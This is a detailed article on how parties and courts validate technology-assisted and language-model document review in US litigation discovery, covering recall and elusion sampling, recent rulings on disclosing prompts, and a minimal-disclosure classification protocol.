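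Grossman and Cormack also recommend that practice, so they object to disclosing the seed set but not to letting an opponent see rejected documents. Guha and colleagues think sharing the non-responsive seed documents is probably unnecessary if the parties use sound software and good measurements. A requesting party can accept that only if it gets the measurements and can check the labels they are based on.

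## How can the other side test the result instead of the training?

A requesting party can do without the seed set only if it can test the finished review another way. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, give a mathematical reason to prefer such a test. They study any process that picks items from a large collection for people to read, with legal discovery as one example, and prove that labels on the picked items, however many there are, cannot establish an upper limit on how much the process missed.

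For any real review, we can imagine a second one in which people read the same documents and gave them the same labels, but every unread document is responsive. Someone who sees only the labels can't tell the two apart. A guarantee based only on the labels that holds in every case must therefore allow for the possibility that every unread document is responsive.

In continuous active learning, an opponent could inspect every training example, agree with every label and still have no guarantee about the documents the process left out. To get one, somebody has to read a sample of those documents.

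In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018), a federal court in Illinois ordered sampling of the documents that keyword searches had excluded. Its *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* opens with Donald Rumsfeld's remark about "known unknowns" and observes that lawyers would sometimes rather not know, because the answer may be bad.

### The Broiler Chicken protocol

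The test that other courts have copied comes from *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, also in Illinois. Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Gilbert (2018), in *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information*, adopted a protocol that Maura Grossman wrote as special master, an outside expert who helps a court with technical disputes.

The order requires a party that uses TAR to name its software and vendor, describe in general terms how it will train the software, and list its quality checks, but it doesn't require the party to hand over a seed set. The other side then has a week to object and may suggest training examples, which the producing party can refuse unless Grossman or the court overrules it.

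The test begins when the producing party believes it has found substantially all the responsive documents:

1. The producing party divides its documents into those its reviewers marked responsive, those its reviewers marked non-responsive, and those nobody read because of the software's ranking.
2. It draws 500 documents at random from the ones marked responsive, 500 from the ones marked non-responsive and 2,000 from the unread ones.
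3. It mixes the 3,000 documents together and removes any sign of where each came from or how a reviewer had labelled it. A lawyer who knows the case then labels them all.
4. It gives the requesting party and the special master a table with each document's new label and the group it came from, a recall estimate, and copies of any responsive, non-privileged documents that it had not already produced or set aside to produce.
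5. The two sides discuss whether the review is complete. If they disagree, the special master decides, and either side can ask the court to overrule her.

A party that reads everything by hand takes nearly the same test, with 2,500 documents from the rejected group and none from the unread group. This avoids holding TAR to a higher standard than manual review, which Judge Peck warned against in *Rio Tinto*.

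The lawyer labels the documents without knowing which group each came from. Every responsive document found in the unread group lowers the recall figure, so a lawyer who knew a document came from there would have a reason to call it non-responsive.

### A worked example

Suppose the manufacturer in the price-fixing case has 1,250,000 emails. Its reviewers have read 250,000 and marked 100,000 of them responsive. The samples give these results:

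| Group | Emails | Sample | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive emails in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 100,000 | 500 | 450 (90%) | 90,000 |
| Marked non-responsive | 150,000 | 500 | 20 (4%) | 6,000 |
| Never read | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 30 (1.5%) | 15,000 |

With these estimates, the order's formula gives:

Recall = 90,000 ÷ (90,000 + 6,000 + 15,000) = 90,000 ÷ 111,000, or about 81%

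The 81% is an imprecise estimate. Each responsive email in the sample of 2,000 represents 500 unread ones, so drawing a few more or fewer by chance changes the estimated number of missed emails by thousands. At 95% confidence, finding 30 responsive emails in the sample is consistent with a true rate of about 1.0% to 2.1%, or roughly 10,000 to 21,000 missed emails. Allowing for chance in all three samples, recall could be from about 76% to 85%. To halve that range, the manufacturer would have to label about four times as many emails.

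Gilbert's order treats the recall figure as a guide. An estimate of 70% to 80% is consistent with a good review, but the parties must also consider how many responsive documents the review missed and whether they matter. In the example, the distributor receives up to 50 missed emails. It has little reason to ask for more if they are routine invoices, but if three from the unread group describe meetings with competitors, there may be well over a thousand more like them.

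### What an elusion test leaves out

Many producing parties sample only the unread documents, a check known as an elusion test, and assume that their reviewers correctly labelled everything they read. In the example, the manufacturer would count all 100,000 emails marked responsive as correct and ignore the 6,000 that its reviewers wrongly rejected. It would calculate recall as 100,000 ÷ 115,000, or 87%, instead of 81%.

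Careless reviewers make the gap much larger. Douglas Forrest, who advises plaintiffs' lawyers, describes a hypothetical review of five million documents in *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists. An elusion test estimates recall at 76%. But the reviewers had wrongly rejected 300,000 responsive documents, and sampling all three groups lowers the estimate to 37%.

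Forrest also cites a study, published by the law firm Redgrave in June 2026, of a continuous active learning review in a federal regulatory matter. The elusion test found no responsive documents in the unread pile, so the software reported 100% recall. An expert then labelled a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how the review had treated each document, and recall came out at 64%. The elusion test was correct about the unread pile, because the reviewers had read the missing documents and rejected them.

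An elusion test is therefore weakest against narrow labelling, which is what the requesting parties in *Winfield* and *FTC v. Uber* suspected.

### What 300 clean documents prove

A sample with no mistakes can also seem more reassuring than it should. If 1% of a large pile were responsive, the chance of drawing 300 documents without finding any responsive ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a party that finds no responsive documents in a sample of 300 can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. For a clean sample of any size *n*, the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which gives 0.99% for 300. A clean sample in *FTC v. Uber* would have shown only that Uber's reviewers were wrong about less than roughly 1% of the seed documents they rejected.

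How reassuring a 1% limit is depends on the size of the unread pile and how much the review has found. In a million unread emails, up to 9,900 could still be responsive. Assuming the reviewers made no mistakes, recall is at least about 90% if the manufacturer has already found 90,000 responsive emails, but could be as low as 34% if it has found only 5,000.

Ruling out a small number of missed documents takes a lot of reading. To show with 95% confidence that a million unread emails contain fewer than 1,000 responsive ones, someone must read about 3,000 at random and find none. To show that they contain fewer than 21, the number of responsive documents for the small request in Guha and colleagues' example, someone must read about 133,000 and find none. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no method can do much better in general, even one that uses each label to choose the next document.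 A party that suspects a gap on a particular subject can read fewer documents by sampling only those that mention it.

They also warn against using the same sample twice. If the manufacturer retrains its software on the emails that a sample turned up, it needs a fresh sample to show that the new review is good. Gilbert's order partly deals with this by requiring the parties to repeat the validation if the review has to continue. But a party that keeps repeating the test may eventually pass by luck, unless the parties agree beforehand how to allow for repeated attempts.

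### One figure for many kinds of document

A good overall recall figure can hide very low recall for one type of document. Suppose a collection contains 800 responsive reports and 200 responsive emails, and the review finds 700 of the reports and 50 of the emails. Overall recall is 750 out of 1,000, or 75%, which is within the range that Gilbert's order describes as consistent with a good review. But recall is 88% for the reports and only 25% for the emails.

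If the 150 missed emails are scattered among a million unread documents, a sample of 2,000 has about a 74% chance of containing none of them.

The parties fought over this in *Epic v. Apple*, the antitrust case about Apple's App Store. In a 2020 letter to the court, which Guha and colleagues quote, Epic complained that 2.2 million of the 3.8 million documents Apple had produced were versions of one automatic email. A service called "iTunes Content Manager" sent it whenever iTunes content changed. Epic said the emails were useless as evidence, even if they were technically responsive, and that counting them would make the validation meaningless.

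Epic estimated that Apple could exceed 75% recall overall while finding only 57% of the responsive documents that weren't automatic emails. The arithmetic is correct. Leaving out the automatic emails, Apple had produced 1.6 million documents. If that was 57% of the other responsive documents, there were about 2.8 million of them and Apple had missed 1.2 million. With the automatic emails added to both the documents found and the total, Apple would have found 3.8 million out of 5 million, or 76%.

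The two sides settled the dispute with a rule that applied to both. The final order excluded from the validation any document that made up more than 2% of the collection. This stops a party from inflating its recall, intentionally or not, with one easy document that appears many times. It would not help with the 200 emails in the earlier example, because no single document there is common enough to be excluded.

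Separate recall figures for each type of document would reveal that kind of failure, if the samples were large enough. The protocol in *Valsartan* moved toward this by drawing its 5,000 validation documents from at least six groups, some of which the parties defined by search queries. Separate figures for each discovery request are harder to produce, because reviewers must decide which request each document answers. Harbison, Grossman and colleagues found in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project* that experienced barristers were very poor at this and became slower and less accurate as the number of categories grew.

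### Two protocols that a special master rejected

In *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation*, plaintiffs accused BASF, Dow and other chemical companies of conspiring to raise the prices of two chemicals used in polyurethane foam. The companies had collected more than ten million documents. Each side asked the court to impose its own search and testing methods. In *Report and Recommendation* (2021), James Francis, a retired judge who served as special master, advised the court to reject both proposals.

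The companies planned to narrow the collection with search terms, estimate the richness of what remained from a random sample of about 2,400 documents, use continuous active learning until they had found 70% of the estimated total of responsive documents, and then run an elusion test. In Francis's example of 100,000 documents, 72 of the 2,400 are responsive, so richness is 3%, the estimated total is 3,000, and the company pauses after finding 2,100. But with a sample that size, the true total could be from about 2,350 to 3,770, so the 2,100 could be from 56% to 89% of the responsive documents. The elusion test in his example then finds an estimated 1,500 more, which lowers recall to 58%, and the review has to resume.

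Francis objected mainly that the companies would measure recall only on the documents left after they applied search terms. Grossman, by then the plaintiffs' expert, gave an example. A company collects a million documents, of which 100,000 are responsive. Its search terms keep 70,000 of the responsive ones, and its software finds 49,000 of those. The company would report 70% recall, although it had found only 49% of the responsive documents.

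The companies had also failed to test what their search terms would miss. They wanted to search for "in person" only where a competitor's name appeared in the same document. Francis pointed out that an employee is at least as likely to write about an in-person meeting "with Joe", and that email would never reach the software.

He also faulted them for ignoring a check that continuous active learning makes easy, which is to look at the last few batches that reviewers read. These indicate what the next batch would contain. Reviewers should continue if the batches contain important documents, but have little reason to if they contain only invoices. The requesting party can judge this from the responsive documents alone, which avoids the objection that it has no right to see irrelevant ones. But the last batches reflect the software's ranking, so they reveal little about emails that the software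 has wrongly ranked near the bottom, which only a random sample can find.

The plaintiffs' plan was much stricter. The companies would have to continue until the last two batches contained no more than 5% to 10% responsive documents, none of them new in substance or more than marginally relevant. They would then draw a blind sample of 5,000 documents from the three *Broiler Chicken* groups and from the documents the search terms had excluded.

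Francis thought a rigid stopping rule would be arbitrary, because a batch could be full of responsive documents of no value. Other judges have preferred a definite rule. Under *Pretrial Order No. 9* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), in the passengers' case against Uber, the company can pause to validate only after at least two consecutive batches, with at least 1,000 documents in total, contain 10% or fewer responsive documents. The judge thought vaguer wording would lead to more disputes.

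Francis also rejected the plaintiffs' demand to count reviewers' mistakes in the recall figure. He wrote that courts had generally not required it and that companies could monitor their reviewers during the review instead. The court could allow for such mistakes by raising the target, perhaps from 70% to 72% or 75%.

That would be roughly enough for ordinary mistakes. In the manufacturer's example, the gap between the elusion figure and the full figure was six points. In the Redgrave study it was 36, which could be found only by sampling the documents that reviewers had rejected. Later rulings have favoured the plaintiffs on this. According to ACEDS, the court in the passengers' case against Uber rejected an elusion-only test in favour of samples of 500, 500 and 2,000 documents.

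### Agreeing on the test in advance

No official body sets a standard test, so the parties have to negotiate one, and a judge has to choose when they cannot agree. Grossman and Gordon Cormack noted in their 2021 chapter, *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools*, that no organisation certified TAR tools or protocols for checking them.

*Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (eDiscovery Today, 2025) describes a dispute in *In re Insulin Pricing Litigation* over how Express Scripts, which manages prescription drug benefits, would train its software, when it would stop, how it would validate the result, which validation documents it would disclose and what recall it should aim for. Magistrate Judge Rukhsanah Singh was reluctant to impose the plaintiffs' measurements on the company, but she thought its elusion-based proposal risked "opaque and potentially unreliable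 recall calculations", so she ordered the *Broiler Chicken* test instead. She accepted that the producing party is best placed to choose how it searches, but required it to show that its check on the result was reasonable.

Judge John Bates of the federal court in Washington, D.C., went further on 10 July 2026 in *In re Class Action Settlement Administration Litigation*. The plaintiffs accuse companies that administer class action settlements of taking kickbacks from banks and financial technology firms that reduced what class members received. The defendants argued that Rule 26(g), the reasonable-inquiry rule, imposes no specific validation requirement. Bates replied that courts routinely require some form of validation because discovery would otherwise be "a black box", as quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Court Agrees with Plaintiffs on Most Disputed Items* (2026). He ordered the producing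 party to establish a validation process and allowed TAR "only if a TAR protocol is agreed in advance".

This gives the requesting party a great deal of bargaining power. In *Hyles*, the producing party could choose its own search method. Under Bates's order, a party that wants to use TAR must first get its opponent's agreement, much as JPMorgan needed Judge Cote's permission in 2012. An opponent that refuses every proposal could limit the other side to keywords and manual review unless the judge steps in. The refusal in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* ten days earlier contrasts with Bates's order, partly because that order set the terms at an early stage of the case.

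Many parties still cannot agree on those terms. In a *Joint Status Report* (2026) from July, lawyers in the Zelis litigation told the court that they had submitted competing TAR protocols and still disagreed about one-time training, search term validation and TAR validation.

### Who labels the validation sample

Under the *Broiler Chicken* protocol, the lawyer who labels the 3,000 documents works for the producing party and may have taken part in the original review. Blind labelling stops the lawyer from favouring one group of documents over another, but it doesn't correct for a lawyer who reads the request too narrowly for every group.

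Suppose a judge would disagree with the manufacturer's lawyers' decision to exclude sales messages. There are 40,000 of these messages, 10,000 among the emails that reviewers rejected and 30,000 among the unread ones. True recall is then 90,000 out of 151,000, or about 60%. The reported figure stays at 81% because the blind lawyer, like the reviewers, labels every sales message non-responsive. The sample would contain about 93 sales messages, but the distributor would not see them, because the protocol gives it only the missed documents that the lawyer considers responsive.

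The distributor would find them if its own reviewers could label the sample, so the blind check that the passengers won against Uber is a much stronger protection. But it burdens the producing party more, because its opponent reads hundreds or thousands of irrelevant documents. The requesting party's reviewers also have an incentive to read the request broadly, since that makes the other side's recall look worse.

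Neutral reviewers would remove the incentives, but they would still disagree. Harbison and colleagues found that reviewers sometimes disagreed widely in a lawsuit over the collapse of an Irish insurance company, which involved a claim worth about $1 billion and more than 300 million documents. Pairs of experienced barristers received the same briefing and reviewed some of the same documents. Agreement within pairs ranged from 56% in one review to 97% in another. In one review by four people, a barrister marked 99% of a batch relevant while a colleague at about the same stage marked 4%. A separate team of solicitors who knew the case well disagreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers disagreed with each other.

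The researchers also tested the same commercial TAR tool in three ways. In the blind test, reviewers labelled a mixed sample without knowing where each document came from. The people who had done the review and a different pair each ran the elusion test once.

| Category of documents | Recall, blind test | Recall, elusion test by the original reviewers | Recall, elusion test by different reviewers |
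|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 88% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 25% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 43% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 59% | 91% | 40% |

The original reviewers' elusion test gave higher recall than the blind test in five of the six categories. Using different reviewers did not reliably fix this, and in category 9 it lowered recall from 91% to 40%. In another category, both elusion tests gave nearly perfect recall because the definition was so vague that reviewers could justify calling almost every document irrelevant. Grossman and Cormack, who took part in the study, had an interest in the outcome because they had developed a rival tool that did better in the blind tests. But the commercial tool's low blind-test results are consistent with the independent Redgrave study.

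With so much disagreement, a fixed pass mark such as 75% means little unless everyone knows who labelled the documents. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, argue that a recall estimate is valid only if the labels behind it are independent of the review, and useful only for comparing one method with another. They propose two ways to build blind labelling into the review, so that the parties can compare TAR's recall with what people would have achieved by reading everything. They tried both in the Irish case.

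The legal standard is whether a search was reasonable, so this kind of comparison suits it better than a pass mark does. If careful manual review would also have found only 65% of the documents, a producing party can fairly say that its software did as well as people could. But the comparison is reliable only if the definition of relevance used for both methods is sound. If the manufacturer's lawyers exclude sales messages in both, the software and the manual review will miss the same emails, and the comparison will not show the omission.

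## What is disclosed when a language model reviews the documents?

The manufacturer's lawyers did not have to write down their rule excluding sales messages, and the distributor could only infer it from labels, if it saw any. Lawyers who use a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, usually do write such rules down, because the model can work from instructions, called prompts, instead of labelled examples. The dispute over training examples is becoming a dispute over who may see the prompts.

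### Instructions in place of examples

The e-discovery company Relativity sells a tool called aiR for Review, which runs on OpenAI's models. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* and Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026), in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, describe how it works. A review goes roughly like this:

1. The lawyers write a prompt that explains the case and says what counts as responsive. It can be as detailed as the manual a law firm gives its human reviewers.
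2. They run the prompt on a sample of documents that people have already labelled, and rewrite it where the model and the people disagree.
3. The model compares the text of every document with the prompt. For each one it returns a score, a recommendation, quotations from the document, a written rationale and the strongest points against its own conclusion.
4. People check samples of the results.

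The distributor could learn more from the prompt than from a seed set. If the prompt included an instruction to treat routine messages between sales staff and customers as non-responsive, the distributor could read it in a few seconds and object at once. To learn the same rule from labels, it would have to read many documents and notice the pattern.

But the results don't depend only on the prompt. A model might not connect "price increase" with an email about a fuel surcharge, while a newer version of the same model might make the connection. The results also depend on how the lawyers revise the prompt. Suppose the first version catches the sales messages, but the people who labelled the test sample had marked them non-responsive. The lawyers will probably add an exclusion so that the model agrees with the labels. Narrow labelling can therefore still distort the review, through the test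 sample instead of the training set, and an opponent who sees only the final prompt won't know that an earlier version found more.

If the distributor had the prompt and the exact model, it could also run them on its own copies of the emails it exchanged with the manufacturer and see which ones the model rejects. That would not reveal anything about the manufacturer's internal emails, but it might produce the specific evidence of failure that judges ask for.

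### LinkedIn discloses its tool and little else

*Schulte v. LinkedIn*, the 30 June 2026 ruling that denied one side figures about the other's review, concerned this tool. Subscribers to LinkedIn's Premium service accuse the company of monopolising its market and overcharging them. In 2023 the parties had negotiated an order on electronic documents that required each side to disclose whether it intended to use TAR to filter out non-responsive documents.

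On 15 May 2026, LinkedIn gave the plaintiffs 25 search strings and said it would run aiR on the documents that matched. When the plaintiffs asked for more information, LinkedIn told them that it had used no seed or training set, that aiR was making the final decisions on responsiveness, and that people were checking samples from each category. There were 204,444 documents to review.

There were no training examples to dispute, so the plaintiffs instead asked the court to stop LinkedIn from narrowing the collection with search strings, to make it run aiR on all the files of 19 employees, and to make it disclose its elusion estimates, error rate and the number of people checking the results. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied all three requests.

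The plaintiffs had argued that any narrowing by search strings would "artificially reduce" what the tool could find. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs had not claimed that any of the 25 strings was too narrow. Beeler followed earlier rulings on TAR, including *Biomet* and *Livingston*, that allow search terms to be applied before the software is used. She also weighed the cost, as the files of just two of the 19 employees came to about 800 gigabytes. She told the parties to discuss the strings within 21 days and come back if they could not agree.

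A requesting party can seldom tell which search strings are too narrow without seeing some of the documents they exclude. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt*, the judge ordered a sample of the excluded documents for that reason.

Beeler refused the figures on two grounds. First, LinkedIn had named its tool, which she called "a form of Technology Assisted Review", and its answers to the follow-up questions went beyond what the 2023 order required. Second, the plaintiffs had shown only the size of the collection, not a specific deficiency in LinkedIn's production. ComplexDiscovery points out that only the producing party can measure elusion. The plaintiffs therefore needed evidence of a failure before they could see the figure most likely to reveal one. They had little time to find that evidence, since LinkedIn had announced the tool only six weeks before the ruling.

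Two days later, another magistrate judge in the same court ordered Uber to give the FTC 300 training documents that Uber's reviewers had rejected. The FTC's evidence was not much stronger than the LinkedIn plaintiffs', but the FTC was complaining about a production already under way, after months of trouble getting documents from Uber. It also asked for documents, while the LinkedIn plaintiffs asked for statistics and staffing numbers. The nearest equivalent in their case would have been a random sample of the documents that aiR had rejected. Berman and colleagues note that the agreed order in *Schulte* limited what LinkedIn had to disclose, and they expect courts to differ more where the parties have no such agreement.

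### Is it the same thing as TAR?

Several law firms welcomed *Schulte* because it created no new rules. DLA Piper (2026), the firm where the former judge Andrew Peck now practises, compares it with his opinion in *Da Silva Moore*. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) calls the ruling the right result, arguing that a language model is one more prediction engine inside the same workflow.

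The comparison holds for testing, because a random sample of rejected documents measures what a review missed, whatever rejected them. It works less well for disclosure. In the 2023 order, "TAR" meant software that people train with labelled examples, at least as lawyers then commonly used the term. LinkedIn could truthfully say that it had no training set, and the instructions that served the same purpose stayed private. The ruling does not decide whether an opponent may ever see them.

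The plaintiffs did not challenge the use of aiR to make the final decisions on responsiveness. Peck and a colleague describe *Schulte* as the first federal decision to accept a generative tool for that purpose, according to ComplexDiscovery, though Beeler did not have to rule on it. Lawyers using older software also left documents unread and still certified that their inquiry was reasonable. If people read only samples, that certification depends on the prompt, the samples and the records of both. Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal was more guarded in *Gormsen v. Meta* in December 2025. It accepted AI that assists human reviewers under rigorous checks, but doubted whether such tools would cope with a case of that complexity.

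The wording of an agreement can produce the opposite result to *Schulte*. The parties in the Zelis antitrust litigation filed competing TAR protocols in June, then told the court on 20 July that they had agreed on one. That protocol, attached to Hartley, Lindner and colleagues' *Joint Progress Report* (2026), defines TAR as supervised machine learning that works from "coding decisions made by human reviewers" and sets a recall floor of 70% for one-time training. A tool that works from a prompt alone doesn't fit that definition, so a party that used one could argue that neither the floor nor the protocol's other duties applied to it.

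Requesting parties do better when they raise the issue before a judge settles the protocol. In *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2025), a copyright suit by visual artists in the same federal district as *Schulte*, the defendants' proposed protocol did not mention validation. EDRM's *Court Holds That an ESI Protocol Must be Specific* quotes the court as saying it was appropriate for a protocol to "meaningfully address validation procedures".

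### Cerebras agrees to disclose its prompts

A week after *Schulte*, a third magistrate judge in Northern California, Robert Illman, approved an agreement that went far beyond anything the LinkedIn plaintiffs had requested. In *James v. Cerebras Systems*, authors accuse a maker of AI chips of training its own language models, Cerebras-GPT, on pirated books. The two sides negotiated a separate set of rules for AI review. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) and Twigger, in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, describe the terms. A party that lets AI decide what it produces must disclose:

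- the identity and version of each model, and where it runs;
- how the party narrowed the collection beforehand, and which kinds of document the AI did not read;
- all prompts, templates and settings, with any later change to a prompt marked up and served within three business days;
- the cutoffs it applied to the scores, how the scores were spread, and how many documents landed in each category;
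- how often it adjusted the prompts or the model during the review, and what difference that made;
- the richness, recall, precision and elusion of the finished review.

People must confirm every privilege decision and check for invented content, excessive summarising and misclassification. The party must also keep logs of its prompt revisions. If a prompt is truly proprietary, the party may withhold it, but must list it and let the other side's lawyers inspect it.

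The agreement also says that a party that wants to run AI on documents already filtered by search terms must disclose this beforehand, discuss it, compare the results with and without the filter, and let its opponent sample the documents the filter removed. The plaintiffs in *Valsartan* and *Schulte* had complained about this combination of methods after the other side had chosen it.

No rule of procedure required these disclosures. Twigger, a lawyer who advises on discovery, would never have agreed to them, and eDiscovery Today was surprised that the parties did not treat the prompts as work product. Twigger's best explanation is that Cerebras's lawyers also defend OpenAI in similar copyright suits, where they had litigated AI disclosures one motion at a time and mostly lost. An agreement at the start may have looked cheaper.

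A party must serve marked-up changes only after it has served its description of the AI review. If the lawyers narrow a prompt in tests before then, the authors might have to ask for the logs to find out. Twigger also asks whether a party must report every update to a model, since suppliers update some tools almost daily. The wording on versions suggests that it must. Only a party with money and experienced vendors could comply with terms like these, so they would be of little use in a small case.

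### What a 3% limit on elusion allows

Under the Cerebras protocol, a party must read a random sample of the documents that the AI excluded. The sample must be large enough to give a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. The standard formula, which assumes the worst case of a pile that is half responsive, gives:

Sample size = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 2,401 documents

That is almost the same as the 2,399 emails in each of MSL's random samples in *Da Silva Moore*. With a margin of five points, which Twigger says is common in TAR, the same formula gives a sample of 385. The tighter margin requires reading about six times as many documents.

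If elusion exceeds 3%, the parties must meet and agree on corrections. Twigger calls this limit aggressive, though that depends on the richness of the collection.

Suppose the AI reviews 100,000 emails, of which 5,000 are responsive, and marks 5,000 as responsive. The other 95,000 make up the null set. At 3% elusion, 2,850 emails in the null set are responsive. The AI has found only 2,150 of the 5,000 responsive emails, a recall of 43%, but the review still meets the elusion limit.

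The table repeats the calculation for other collections of 100,000 emails. In each row, elusion is exactly 3%, and the number of emails the AI marks responsive equals the number that are actually responsive.

| Richness | Responsive emails | Null set | Missed at 3% elusion | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3,000 | 97,000 | 2,910 | 3% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 95,000 | 2,850 | 43% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 90,000 | 2,700 | 73% |
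| 20% | 20,000 | 80,000 | 2,400 | 88% |

At a richness of 3%, a tool that picked emails at random would meet the limit. In *Garner*, where about one in 700 of Amazon's documents was responsive, a party could have produced nothing and reported an elusion of 0.14%.

The larger sample does make the estimate more reliable. Suppose 72 of the 2,401 sampled emails, or 3%, are responsive. Given the 2,150 emails found, the true recall would probably be between 38% and 49%. With a sample of 385, the range would be about 30% to 58%. With either sample, the authors would see a poor recall figure, because the protocol also requires a party to report recall and richness. They could complain, but the agreed trigger for corrections would not help them. A minimum for recall, like the one in the Zelis protocol, would have covered this case.

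Sampling the AI's rejections fixes one fault of the ordinary elusion test, which misses documents that people have read and wrongly rejected, as in the review that Redgrave studied. If a language model makes all the responsiveness decisions, every document it rejected belongs to the null set, and the sample is drawn from all of them. The sample still misses whatever the search terms removed. The producing party also labels the sample, and it may apply the same narrow definition of responsiveness that it used in its prompt. Under the Cerebras protocol, the authors can read that definition, so they have a way to notice the problem.

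### Prompts from litigants and experts

Judges have ruled in several settings on whether work-product protection covers prompts, and the results depend mostly on who wrote the prompt and why.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court held that a litigant's own prompts were protected because, as Twigger summarises the reasoning, an AI platform is a tool and not a person. A party can lose the protection by sharing its material with an adversary, but typing a question into a program isn't that kind of sharing. *Morgan v. V2X* reached the same result for a person without a lawyer. According to Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026), *United States v. Heppner* reached the opposite result for someone who had used such a tool outside the relationship with a lawyer.

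Expert witnesses have less protection, since the other side is entitled to test how they reached their opinions. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*, an environmental suit over a fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut, the foundation's expert was the Harvard historian of science Naomi Oreskes. She had to find useful documents in the oil companies' large production, and a research assistant, Alexander Kaurov, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to filter them. Oreskes testified that she used "AI as a sieve".

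Shell asked for the prompts. According to eDiscovery Today's *Enviro Group Can't Delay* (2026), the foundation replied that Oreskes had used AI only to cull a large collection and had not relied on it in the analysis. It also said that the parties' agreement to keep "expert notes" private covered the prompts, and that there were no prompts, only search terms, which it had already handed over.

In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish rejected all of these arguments. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) explains that he treated the filtering as part of the expert's method and thought an agreement would have to be "quite clear" to keep prompts out of discovery. He would ordinarily have accepted the foundation's word that nothing more existed, but a declaration by the research assistant had mentioned a "prompt". According to the law firm Dechert,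 he warned of possible sanctions if the foundation's statements proved untrue. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) describes the order as apparently the first of its kind in a federal court.

The district judge, Vernon Oliver, paused the order while he considered the foundation's objections, then upheld it in November 2026. He also relied on a second ground, the rule that an expert's report must state the basis for the expert's opinions. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that he counted prompts used to choose the documents an expert reads as part of that basis. On this view, the expert must disclose them with the report even if the opponent doesn't ask. The foundation has until 18 December to comply. It told Shell in 2025 that nobody had stored the experimental prompts, so Shell may never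 learn what the earlier versions would have found.

An expert's prompts can be revealing. In a $61 million lawsuit over an explosion that killed three people, an expert witness for the manufacturer 3M used ChatGPT to write a report, and the prompts became public. *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) takes its title from one of them.

### Prompts that lawyers write to review documents

None of these rulings decides whether a requesting party may see the prompts used to sort the other side's documents. Arnold & Porter thinks prompts written by lawyers are probably protected as opinion work product, which covers a lawyer's own thinking. Berman and colleagues consider the question open. They expect producing parties to compare prompts with the manuals for human reviewers, which courts generally protect, and they advise lawyers to label their prompts as work product.

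The argument for protection is stronger for prompts than it was for seed sets. A prompt may describe the case in the lawyer's own words, name the people who matter and explain which events would hurt the client. Hixson told Uber that labels cannot be secret if the produced documents aren't, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a text that the lawyer wrote and would never have produced.

The part of the prompt that defines responsiveness serves the same purpose as a list of search terms. LinkedIn disclosed its 25 search strings without a dispute, and in *Romero v. Allstate* the court held that search terms are not work product. The foundation in the Shell case described its prompts as search terms in an attempt to show that it had nothing left to disclose. A judge could order disclosure of the definition that the model applied and protect the lawyer's account of the case. Lawyers could make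 this easier by writing the two parts separately.

Whether a party must disclose the model's written rationales is a different question, because no lawyer wrote them. Berman and colleagues think courts might order disclosure in some cases. A sample of rationales for rejected documents could show an opponent that the model had been treating sales messages as irrelevant. But it would also reveal what those documents were about, so the producing party could raise the objection from *Biomet* that a requesting party has no right to irrelevant material. A rationale is also generated text, so it may not accurately describe what led to the score.

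Judges can check a prompt without exposing it by reading it privately, as Judge Parker did with New York City's account of its training in *Winfield*. The Cerebras rule, which lets only the opposing lawyers inspect proprietary prompts, protects trade secrets well. It protects work product much less, since opposing lawyers are the people a lawyer most wants to keep it from.

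## Can a protocol protect a requesting party that does not trust the producing party?

To check the manufacturer's labels with a blind sample, the distributor must read irrelevant documents that the manufacturer would rather keep private. Computer scientists at Northwestern University have therefore asked how few irrelevant documents a producing party must reveal to prove that it has handed over all the responsive ones.

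Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan (2022), in *Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure*, answer the question for an idealised case. They make three assumptions:

- A neutral third party holds all the documents. It can do calculations but cannot judge whether a document is responsive. A court could play this role, or the company that stores the manufacturer's email.
- Both sides can recognise a responsive document when they read it, and a judge settles any disagreement.
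- The software turns each document into a point in space, and a flat boundary, called a linear classifier, puts every responsive document on one side and every other document on the other, with no exceptions.

The protocol then goes like this:

1. The manufacturer gives the neutral all its documents and says which ones it considers responsive. The neutral provisionally treats the rest as non-responsive.
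2. If no flat boundary separates the two groups, the neutral sends the distributor everything and the protocol ends.
3. Otherwise, the neutral takes each document in the non-responsive group, switches its label to responsive, and checks whether a flat boundary could still separate the groups. If so, the document is critical, because the other labels don't settle what it is.
4. The neutral sends the distributor the documents marked responsive and the critical ones.
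5. The distributor labels them, and the judge decides any disputes.
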